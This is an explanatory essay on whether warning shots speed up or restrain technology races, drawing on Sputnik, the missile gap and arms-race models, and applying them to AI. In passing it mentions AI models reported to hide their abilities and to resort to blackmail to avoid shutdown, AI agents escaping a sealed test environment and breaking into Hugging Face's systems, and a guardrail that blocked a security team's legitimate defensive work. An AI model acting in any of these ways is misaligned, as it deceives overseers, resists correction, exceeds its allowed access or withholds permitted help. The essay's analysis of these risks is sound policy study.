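# Can a Warning Shot Speed Up a Technology Race? Sputnik, Rivalry and the Response to AI Incidents

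## What a warning shot is, and why its effect on a race is disputed

A warning shot is a striking event, short of the worst case, that makes a known or suspected danger hard to ignore. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for example, the reactor core partly melted and little radiation escaped, but reactor safety became a national question in the United States within days. *Warning shots a theory*, a 2026 blog post, says many people believe, without much argument, that governments will do nothing about large-scale AI risk until a system goes rogue and people die, as at Chernobyl or on September 11. Many people have told its author that they hope for such an event. The post argues that this hope is grim and probably unnecessary, since concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026 and job losses could create the political will to act without a catastrophe.

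The hope assumes that people will slow down once they see the danger. Writers on AI cite Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, as one precedent for the power of such events. But the United States responded to Sputnik by spending more and moving faster.

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, compares a warning shot to a routine blood test. Its author ate pizza several times a week, knew that this was unhealthy, and changed nothing until a test showed high triglycerides. The author thinks Sputnik affected Americans in the same way. They already knew vaguely about the Soviet atom bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile test of August 1957, and the satellite added little to those facts except a sense of what they meant. On this account, AI has not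 yet had a comparable event. Reports of models that hide their abilities, or resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown, are public and have changed little.

Most of the essay is about whether anyone would still hear a warning. Political groups now get their news from separate feeds, so one camp can dismiss what alarms another. AI progress comes month by month, with fewer moments as obvious to outsiders as the release of ChatGPT. People also fear different things about AI. A Pause AI rally in London in early 2026 drew some people worried about human extinction and others worried about human creativity, whereas Americans in 1957 shared a fear of the Soviet Union. The essay discusses Sputnik's effect on the race only near the end: "It didn't lead to restraint; it led to a sprint." An AI warning shot could just as easily help those who want to beat China to superintelligence, and the essay concludes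 that the outcome depends on "the framing, the politics, and the fear".

The essay asserts that conclusion without demonstrating it. It examines only one historical case in detail and does not rank the three factors. The blood test example also has one patient and no competitor, so it leaves out the difficulty with Sputnik, where learning that a rival was ahead could be a reason to speed up.

### The terms

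Some definitions of "warning shot" settle the dispute in advance because they specify the effect the event must have. *Warning shot*, an entry in the EA Forum wiki, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of something comparably final) by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. An event that sped up a dangerous race, and so raised the risk, would not count. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, also defines the term by the change an event produces in governments, AI researchers and other relevant people. The wiki entry uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, catastrophe or not, and "fire alarm" for a sign that makes the danger common knowledge, though it notes that writers use all three terms interchangeably. Whether warning shots speed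 up races is an open question only if the definition doesn't specify the response. The definition at the head of this section leaves the response open, and it is also wider, since it covers events like Sputnik that harmed nobody.

A technology race is a contest in which each side thinks being first matters, and so sets its pace by what it believes the other is doing. American politicians describe AI in these terms. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes Senator Ted Cruz on the need to "outrace" China in innovation, and Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". The article itself rejects the idea of a race that the country must win at all costs. An event that changes these beliefs can therefore change the speed of a race without changing either side's real position in it.

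A sprint is a sudden rise in spending, priority or speed of deployment in response to an event, such as the increase in federal funding for American science and education after Sputnik. Restraint is a pause, limit, rule or agreement that slows or restricts development beyond what the parties had already planned. In a 1963 treaty, for example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A government may respond with both at once, for instance by doubling a research budget and tightening its safety rules in the same month.

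Two more terms describe why a rival's presence matters. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make another feel less safe, so both arm. For example, a state that builds AI tools to find holes in its own networks can also use them to break into others' networks, and a neighbour that cannot tell which use is intended will want the same tools. Preemption means acting early to keep a rival from acting first, as when a company releases a product in spring because it expects a competitor's in summer.

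Framing is presenting an event so that one cause, one culprit and one remedy stand out. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that framing plays a large role in whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a threat that calls for exceptional measures. They give the example of British policymakers, who treated COVID-19 as a security threat and so gained access to resources that they could not otherwise have used.

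A policy window is a short period after an event in which governments can adopt proposals that were stuck. For example, new capital rules for banks went through after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Wilkinson and colleagues note that such windows close when attention moves on, interests dig in again or another crisis arrives. The existence of a window doesn't determine which proposals get through. In 1957, Sputnik helped people whose proposal for more science funding had been stuck. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, the engineer and wartime research chief Vannevar Bush had wanted a National Science Foundation that would start with $33.5 million, but the foundation got $3.5 million in its first full year.

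### Evidence of danger and evidence of a rival's lead

An event can reveal two different things about a technology, and much of the disagreement about warning shots comes from running them together.

An event gives evidence of danger when it shows the harm a technology can do to everyone, including its owner. A reactor explosion, for example, contaminates the country that built the reactor before any other. An event gives evidence of a rival's lead when it shows how far a competitor has got. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an efficient AI model. An opinion piece in The Hill reported that people were hailing the model as a "Sputnik moment", and the piece called for a swift American response. The model had injured nobody, but people were alarmed that a Chinese company had made it.

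Evidence that a technology is likely to hurt its owner gives both sides in a race a reason for caution and makes being first less attractive, while evidence that a rival has pulled ahead makes catching up the natural response. Neither response is certain. For example, a government may accept that a system is dangerous and still prefer to build it before an adversary does.

Sputnik counts as evidence of a rival's lead, though it frightened people and so is easily mistaken for evidence of danger. Americans asked what would stop the Soviet Union from orbiting a larger satellite carrying nuclear warheads. They feared rockets in Soviet hands, and building more American rockets seemed to be the solution. An event showing that rockets endangered whoever launched them would have been evidence of danger, and a poor argument for building more.

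Many events carry both. In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models that anyone can download. OpenAI's researchers had switched off many of the safeguards on two of their most advanced models to test the models' hacking skills, and the models got out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. *The canary in the AI coal mine*, an opinion column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, took the breach as evidence of danger and concluded that speed was pushing safety aside in both the United States and China.

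Others drew a lesson about competitiveness from the same breach. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face's security team tried to use a leading American model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work, so the team turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Z.ai. ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said American laboratories risked falling behind Chinese competitors. David Sacks, who had been the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued for fewer restrictions, saying that limiting American models on tasks which Chinese models handle was "only making ourselves less competitive". ECNS is a Chinese state-run outlet and Delangue's company depends on open models, but the company did describe the guardrail problem on its own blog.

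The phrase "Sputnik moment" can refer to an event that speeds up a race or to one that prompts work on safety. *40,000 reasons to worry about AI safety*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a possible moment of each kind. The first would set off a calamitous race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). The post suggests this may already have happened when OpenAI released its GPT models, which pushed Google to take more risk. The second would be a crisis that brings heavy investment in safety research and regulation. The post's candidate is an experiment in which an AI system for drug discovery came up with 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours.

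### How to tell whether an event sped a race up

The obvious method is to compare the years before an event with the years after it. For a technology that was already growing, this will nearly always find acceleration. Suppose a space agency spent 100 million dollars in the year before a shock, had an approved plan to spend 150 million in the year after, and in the end spent 160 million. Spending rose by 60 million, but 50 million of that was coming anyway. With B for spending before, P for the plan and A for what the agency actually spent:

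A − B = (P − B) + (A − P)

Only the last term, 10 million dollars in this case, can be the effect of the event. That term can be negative even when spending rises. If the agency had spent 120 million, its spending would have grown by a fifth, but someone would have cut it below the planned amount.

The same comparison works for deployment dates and safety rules. A missile that enters service two years ahead of the schedule drawn up before the shock is a sign of a sprint, but anxious speeches about a missile that arrives on schedule are not. A safety rule that regulators had already drafted and adopt on the planned date is no evidence of restraint, but we do learn something if they adopt it early, tighten it or quietly drop it. The three measures can move in different directions, so a single verdict of "faster" or "slower" may hide part of what happened.

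Some familiar claims about Sputnik look weaker by this measure. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* reports that by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled from its level before the satellite, and that by 1960 federal education funding was almost six times what it had been in 1953. Both are before-and-after figures, and the second starts four years before the launch. They are compatible with a large effect but cannot show its size. A claim about missiles in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) is more useful because it addresses what would otherwise have happened. It says that the American rush to close a supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union "hastened the advent of ICBMs", the intercontinental missiles that leave a president minutes to respond to a warning of attack, and that better intelligence could have delayed them. This claim can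 be checked against deployment schedules from before the scare.

One weakness of the test is that someone has to decide what counts as a plan. Bush's $33.5 million, for example, was a proposal, and Congress voted only a tenth of it. Adopted budgets, signed schedules and published drafts are safer baselines than hopes. Plans also change for reasons unrelated to the shock, such as an election or a recession, so the comparison is most trustworthy over a short period and with the last plan made before the event. The test is harder to apply to private companies because they seldom publish their schedules, and a company that announces a delay after an incident may already have been running late.

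### The competing views

One view is that shocks speed up a race. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* argues that the perception of an AI arms race is itself likely to speed up risky development. If so, a shock that strengthens that perception would speed it up further.

A second view is that shocks restrain a race, because a crisis can make coordination possible where rivalry had blocked it. Wilkinson and colleagues, who have made the most careful recent case for this view, argue that the prospects for coordination are best when the harm falls equally on all the major powers and leaves no room for "claims of strategic advantage".

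A third view is that shocks change little. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people have mostly shrugged off AI's warning signs so far. It adds that people might even use a disaster caused by a weak AI system as an argument for rushing ahead with a stronger one.

The remaining view is that a warning shot can either slow a race or speed it up, and people who hold this view disagree about what makes the difference. Some say it depends on what the event reveals, because evidence of danger tends to produce restraint, while evidence of a rival's lead tends to speed up the race. Others say it depends on how the event is framed and on the surrounding politics. If the first group is right, an analyst who knows what an incident revealed can make a fair guess at the response before any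 politician has spoken. If the second group is right, the same incident could have led to either response, and the people who explain it in the first few days influence the race more than the incident does.

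## The case that shocks speed races up: Sputnik and the missile gap

Sputnik is the main example for anyone who thinks shocks speed up races. In the sixteen months after the launch, the United States put its first satellites into orbit, founded a space agency and a military research agency, and began to pay for scientific education that Congress had been refusing to fund. For about four years, many American officials also believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, when it was behind. It is harder to say how much of the American effort Sputnik caused, because several of the programmes remembered as responses to it were already years old in October 1957.

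### From the R-7 to NASA

The first shock was the R-7, an intercontinental missile that Soviet engineers first flew successfully on 21 August 1957 and the news agency TASS announced five days later. On 4 October a modified R-7 put Sputnik 1 into orbit. The satellite was an aluminium ball 22 inches across that sent out a radio beep. Roger Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, draws attention to its weight of 183 pounds. The first satellite planned for Vanguard, the American project, was to weigh 3.5 pounds. On 3 November Soviet engineers launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. A rocket that could lift that much could probably also carry a heavy bomb to another continent.

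Public alarm was less widespread than is often claimed. NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air*, a chapter of an official history, describes some Americans going outside on the first night to look for a moving light, while others stayed in to watch the premiere of a television comedy. Launius writes that the mood was hysterical by the next day. But the political analyst Samuel Lubell, who studied public opinion about Sputnik, found no sign of panic. Politicians, journalists and scientists seem to have been the most frightened.

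President Dwight Eisenhower went on television on 7 November, showed viewers a nose cone recovered from a missile flight, and named James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. On 25 November Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings that kept missiles and satellites in the news for weeks. The White House then invited the press to watch a Vanguard test launch on 6 December. The rocket rose about three feet and exploded. An Army team under Wernher von Braun, which the Pentagon had authorised as a backup in November, launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958.

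New institutions and funding followed within months. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) on 7 February 1958. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, and on 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about a billion dollars over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress raised the National Science Foundation's appropriation for 1959 to $134 million, almost $100 million more than the year before.

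The education funding is the clearest effect of the shock. In the summer of 1957 the House of Representatives had rejected a bill to help build schools, and disputes over segregation, church schools and federal control had defeated earlier bills. The same Congress passed the education act a year later, once supporters could present it as a defence measure.

According to a NASA history, the agency began work on 1 October 1958 with 8,240 staff and a budget of about $340 million. But 8,000 of those staff came from an existing aviation research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had been spending about $100 million a year. Some of the additional money came with projects that Eisenhower transferred from elsewhere in the government, so the difference between the two budgets overstates what Sputnik added.

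Eisenhower also held the space effort back. When Republican leaders discussed a Moon shot with him on 4 February 1958, he replied that he would rather have a good Redstone, an Army missile, since "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". He agreed to let the work go ahead only if an existing rocket could do the job. The large sums came after April 1961, when the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth and Eisenhower's successor, John F. Kennedy, responded by promising to land men on the Moon. By the mid-1960s NASA was spending more than $5 billion a year, which owed at least as much to this second shock and the change of president as to Sputnik.

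### How analysts arrived at a missile gap

The missile gap was the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have many more intercontinental missiles than the United States, though nobody had counted the Soviet missiles. Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the controversy, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the forecast back to an earlier mistake about bombers.

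In July 1955 American attachés in Moscow counted 28 new Bison bombers at an air show. Air Force analysts assumed the factory had built about twice that many. They worked out its floor space from German wartime photographs, applied a learning curve (the rate at which a plant speeds up with practice), and assumed a second factory would follow. From this, the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed forecast of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. The figure was easier to believe because American planners thought a Soviet attack would need roughly that many.

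CIA economists, who knew Soviet factory markings well, then looked at the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building in batches of five, while the Air Force forecast assumed batches of ten, so production was about half the assumed rate.

The economists won the argument just as Sputnik went up. The agencies dropped the large bomber forecast in their estimate of 12 November 1957 and predicted 500 operational Soviet missiles by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if Soviet leaders ordered a crash programme. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence produced this forecast by keeping the number 500 and replacing the word "bombers" with "ICBMs". The United States expected to have 24 Atlas missiles ready in 1960 and 65 in 1961, so the gap appeared very large.

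The Gaither committee had reported five days earlier. The National Security Council had called for its study in April 1957, before Sputnik, as part of an inquiry into fallout shelters. More than ninety people took part, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian, and under its chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, the committee widened its work into a review of the country's whole nuclear defence. In *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), it warned that from about 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it for shelters, and 600 Atlas and Titan missiles instead of the 80 then planned. War Room, a US Army War College publication, calls the committee's work the epitome of worst-case planning. Kaplan adds that its members had no way of knowing how little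 evidence supported the intelligence forecasts of Soviet strength.

The first reason for doubt came from missile tests. The United States could monitor the Soviet test ranges by radar from Turkey, and by August 1958 the CIA had counted only six intercontinental flights. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that made Atlas, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the true number had to be higher. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so six were too few for the forecast of 100 missiles in the field by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier was right that the figures conflicted, but the count was correct and the forecast was wrong. An interagency committee looked for uncounted tests and found none.

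A year later Dulles put the question to a panel of missile specialists led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. They had expected the Soviet total to reach 30 or 40 tests by then, but it had reached only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, not as a crash effort. The agencies then began to lower their forecasts, but too slowly.

The table gives successive American estimates of the number of Soviet missile launchers in mid-1961. Most of the figures come from Bird and Bird. The August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last row comes from a declassified estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The main figure in that row is for September rather than mid-1961.

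| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |

Later analysis put the actual number in mid-1961 at four.

The agencies held on to the high numbers for so long partly because it was hard to prove that the missiles did not exist. The U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet, had photographed the Soviet test centres but missed most of the places where missiles might be deployed. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers, claimed in briefings that the Russians had hidden missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. But Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of the predicted size would need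 as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any trace of them.

Satellite photographs settled the argument. In August 1960 the first fully successful flight of CORONA, a secret reconnaissance satellite, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the following year analysts checked suspected sites and found that most had no missiles or were only starting construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's claims were a bluff. The September estimate also offered a reason for the small force. The R-7 was reliable but cumbersome, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders had probably decided to build only a few and press on with a smaller successor.

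### Who gained from the high estimates

A large Soviet force justified a large American one, and a bigger share of the defence budget for the Air Force. SAC could cite each Soviet missile both as another target to destroy and as another threat to American bombers on the ground. Convair stood to sell more Atlas missiles. Lanphier took his suspicions to his old boss, Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who was preparing to run for president. Kennedy also used the missile gap in the 1960 campaign. The high numbers were useful to Khrushchev too. In February 1959, while pressing the West to give way over Berlin, he announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing intercontinental missiles.

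The Army and Navy had an interest in low estimates of Soviet missile numbers, because a small Soviet force would weaken the Air Force's claim on the budget. Partly for this reason, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took their figures seriously. Yet in the summers of 1960 and 1961 their estimates were closer to the truth than anyone else's, so knowing who benefited from an estimate wasn't enough to tell whether it was wrong.

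Some people who spread the high numbers believed they were being careful. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with 150 or 250 missiles, well below the 500 they had read about. But the CIA had stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors after 1958, the year the forecast peaked. RAND's analysts did not know that the other agencies had since cut their numbers, or that some now predicted 50.

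### Why Eisenhower could not calm the public

Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap. When the charge began to spread in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out why the Soviet bombers predicted in earlier estimates had never appeared. Goodpaster reviewed the estimates and reported that they had relied on a second factory that nobody had seen and on false production rates. Eisenhower concluded that he could resist another such scare.

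Eisenhower could not explain this in public. The U-2 flights violated Soviet airspace, and no member of Congress knew about them. When Symington told him in August 1958 that the intelligence agencies were misleading him, Eisenhower replied, without elaborating, that the senator's sources could not know everything. Officials denied the gap without giving reasons, and many senators decided that the officials were either incompetent or lying.

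The evidence was also less complete than some later accounts imply. Bird and Bird say that U-2 photographs never showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had in the field, which was the main question. This was partly because Eisenhower cautiously stopped the overflights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, under pressure from Soviet protests and from advisers who hoped for an arms agreement. He later resumed them under political pressure at home. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended for good.

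The administration made things worse by changing its story. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because analysts were now estimating what Soviet leaders intended to build rather than what they could build. Dulles insisted there was new evidence as well as a new method. But Johnson wanted to know why the method had changed, and a suspicious listener could easily have thought the administration had picked the one that gave the more reassuring estimate.

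The administration's tone mattered too. At Johnson's hearings in 1957, Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, testified that rocket programmes had not sped up since Sputnik and did not need to. Johnson replied that Americans were apparently to eat their cake and have whipped cream on it. According to a NASA history, Eisenhower's greatest error was to miss the psychological side of being first into space. That seems right for October 1957. But a different tone would not have helped much in 1960, when critics wanted numbers and the evidence behind them was secret. Eisenhower arranged intelligence briefings for Kennedy and Johnson that July, but Kennedy kept talking about the missile gap. In February 1961, Kennedy's own defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap.

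### What Sputnik added to the missile programmes

Quarles could say that nothing needed speeding up because the main missiles were already well advanced. In 1951 the Air Force had given Convair a contract for the missile that became Atlas, and in September 1955 Eisenhower had made intercontinental missiles a top national priority. The first Atlas test failed in June 1957. Work on two shorter-range missiles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter, began in late 1955, and both had flown successfully before Sputnik. The Navy started Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from underwater, in December 1956. Even if the Sputnik launch had failed, the United States would still have had intercontinental missiles around the end of the decade.

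The shock mainly changed how many missiles the country built and how soon some of them arrived. The Pentagon had expected to choose between Thor and Jupiter, but in November 1957 McElroy ordered both into production. In January 1958 Eisenhower asked Congress to add about $1.3 billion to the current year's defence budget of roughly $38 billion, an increase of a little over 3 per cent. The next month the Air Force got approval to develop Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that crews could launch within minutes. Bird and Bird describe new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

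Polaris gives the cleanest comparison with an earlier schedule. Before Sputnik, the Navy planned to have the first submarine ready in 1963. It then brought the date forward, and the *George Washington* went on patrol with sixteen missiles in November 1960. For Atlas and Titan, the change was in quantity. The government had planned 80 of them before Gaither's committee asked for 600, and by the end of 1963 it had more than 200, in addition to the first few hundred Minutemen. Compared with the last plans made before Sputnik, Sputnik and the missile gap together produced a real sprint. They should not get credit for Atlas itself, or for the decision to build missiles that could reach the Soviet Union.

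Sputnik's effect is hard to separate from that of the false forecasts that followed it. The extra money in January 1958 came too early for the 1960 campaign to have influenced it, and was probably due mostly to the two Sputniks and the Gaither report. Much of the later growth came after three years of argument over the forecasts. Without them, the first shock might have faded once Explorer 1 was in orbit.

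The sprint also produced CORONA, a CIA reconnaissance satellite programme. Eisenhower approved it in February 1958, four months after Sputnik, although the Air Force had been working on such satellites for some years. The rush into space therefore probably brought forward the photographs that disproved the missile gap.

### Was the sprint a mistake?

The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on false arms races argues that the United States never needed to hurry. The Soviet Union did not have the lead that was supposed to let it strike first, so the rushed American build-up deterred nothing. On this account, the rush made the short decision times of the missile age arrive sooner. The article calls this "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up that poorly suits a state's real security needs.

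The article misstates the 1961 intelligence estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles. The published text gives 10 to 25 launchers, and the Air Force dissented with a figure of about 50. The article follows Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND during the scare, in saying that the estimate counted exactly four missiles, which is the number that later analysis supports. The argument about deterrence doesn't depend on which figure is right, since the United States already had about forty missiles, by Ellsberg's count, and well over a thousand bombers. But the estimate also counted another 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, and described even the small intercontinental force as a grave threat to some American cities.

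The claim about decision time is harder to accept as it stands. A missile flies between the two countries in about half an hour, while a bomber takes hours. But Soviet engineers had shown with the R-7 that they could build such a missile before the United States sprinted, so the United States would have faced it even if it had chosen to go slowly. The sprint also brought Polaris submarines into service about three years early, and a president whose missiles are safe under the sea has less need to fire them before an attack lands. The argument fits Minuteman better, because it was a fast-launching land-based missile and the United States went on to build 1,000 of them.

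Those 1,000 missiles also cast doubt on the article's remedy, better intelligence. By September 1961 the government had excellent intelligence that the gap did not exist, yet it deployed most of the Minuteman force after that. Kennedy had promised a build-up, contractors and the Air Force wanted it, and officials could keep it going without claiming that the Soviet Union was ahead. Better intelligence in 1958 might have done more, because fewer people had committed themselves by then. Even so, Eisenhower knew enough to doubt the scare and still made some concessions to it.

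The article's second example comes from the Second World War. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a full effort after his advisers told him that a bomb would take three or four years. According to the article, the scientists were still right to urge speed, given what they knew. The same reasoning applies to the missile gap, since a sprint that turns out to be unnecessary may have been reasonable when it began. The case for speed was much stronger in November 1957, after two Sputniks and with almost no view into the Soviet Union, than in 1960, when the missing tests had been a puzzle for two years.

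The article draws on the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a state can fake progress in AI fairly easily and lure its rivals into chasing abilities that nobody has. Khrushchev did something similar with missiles, even though they are large, need railways and launch pads, and show up in photographs. Software has none of these features, so a false lead in AI could take longer to expose.

### Restraint in the same years

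While they were racing to build missiles, Washington and Moscow also stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. From 1 July to 21 August, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out whether each side could detect the other's tests. They agreed that a network of 160 to 170 land stations, with some ships, could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began. Britain joined, and the talks opened on 31 October. After two last Soviet tests in early November, none of the three countries exploded a nuclear weapon for almost three years.

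The main pressure for the halt came from public fear of radioactive fallout, which began several years before Sputnik. But Sputnik, which had helped the Air Force get its missiles, also contributed to the halt. Eisenhower responded to the shock in part by moving a committee of scientists into the White House under Killian, and in April 1958 the committee told him that a test ban would serve American interests. Until then, most of the technical advice he heard on the subject had come from weapons laboratories and officials who opposed a ban.

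The Antarctic Treaty came out of the same scientific programme as the first satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union had both planned their first launches for the International Geophysical Year, a joint study of the Earth that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Twelve countries also put research stations in Antarctica as part of the programme. In May 1958, seven months after Sputnik, Eisenhower invited the other eleven governments to negotiate a treaty, and all twelve signed it on 1 December 1959. It banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and gave each country the right to inspect the others' stations. This was a real limit, backed by inspection, but it was easier to agree on because none of the twelve had forces there that it wanted to keep.

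Neither agreement covered missiles. The two sides did try to discuss surprise attack, the danger that had frightened Americans in 1957, at a separate Geneva conference in November and December 1958. The Western experts wanted to discuss technical ways of monitoring each other's forces, while the Soviet delegation wanted to discuss disarmament in Europe, and the conference ended without agreement. The testing halt lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed its tests, three weeks before American intelligence officially abandoned the idea of a missile gap.

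## Why a rational rival may speed up after a warning: the models

Part of the American missile build-up rested on estimates that turned out to be wrong, but a calm, well-informed government might also speed up after a warning. Several researchers have studied this possibility with mathematical models, reducing a race to a few quantities and calculating what each side would do if it pursued its own interests. The models can't predict how a real government will behave, but they show which assumptions produce a sprint, and therefore what an event would have to change to prevent one.

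### How arming spirals

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), traces arms races back to the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in the 1970s. In what scholars call the spiral model, one country arms in response to another, the other takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both arm again.

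An AI race could spiral in a way that is hard to stop. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect governments to disagree about who is ahead, because AI is harder to count than missiles. Each government may also fear that a rival's sudden advance will leave it far behind.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, had put a similar process into equations long before Jervis. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them in this form:

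dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. a and b measure "fatigue", the burden of a country's own arms, which slows further growth. g and h stand for grievances, which lead a country to arm regardless of its rival's level of arms.

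Suppose that x and y are annual arms spending in billions of dollars, that a and b are 1, that k and l are 0.5, and that both grievances are 10. Spending then settles at 20 billion on each side. If a shock raises the first country's grievance from 10 to 13, its spending rises to 24 billion. The second country has no new grievance, but its spending rises to 22 billion because it reacts to the first country's arms. Without that reaction, the first country's spending would have stopped at 23 billion.

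If the fright passes and the grievance returns to 10, both countries drift back to 20 billion. If the fright lasts, they settle at the higher level. This is true as long as ab is greater than kl, meaning the burden of arms outweighs the reaction to the rival's arms. With k and l at 1.2, the effect of even a short fright would keep growing after the fright had passed.

A mistaken estimate has the same effect as a grievance. If the first country thinks its rival has 6 billion more in arms than it does, the term ky rises by 3, just as if g had gone from 10 to 13. In a stable race, the extra arms should disappear once the country corrects its estimate. But the United States kept building missiles after it disproved the missile gap. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, a critic of the model, who thought countries arm mainly because of pressures in their own armaments policy and not in reaction to a rival.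 His explanation fits the later missile build-up better than the model does.

Evidence of danger would change different terms in the equations. If an accident made both countries find their arms more of a burden, a and b would rise. If both rose from 1 to 1.25, each country's spending would settle at about 13 billion.

The evidence for the equations is weak. Richardson applied them to the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, and took its exponential growth as support. But as Smith notes, spending could also grow like this because of domestic pressures, or because both sides were responding to a third. Statistical studies have found few pairs of countries whose spending follows a stable pattern of action and reaction. India and Pakistan looked like a better case than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both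 became nuclear powers.

Richardson described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In the later models, rivals do think through their choices, and in some of them they still race at full speed.

### What rivals do when they know where they stand

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

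A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 1, the team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In the model, teams can become more dangerous by learning more about each other. Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and each team's skill could be anything from 0 to 2. According to the paper's formulas, if neither team knows even its own skill, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own skill, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and to 42 per cent if each also knows the other's skill.

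In this last case, the leader's care equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more care than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a care level of 0.8, and one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2. An event that shows a rival is much closer than the leader thought can therefore cut the leader's precautions by three-quarters, even though nobody has learned anything new about the technology's dangers.

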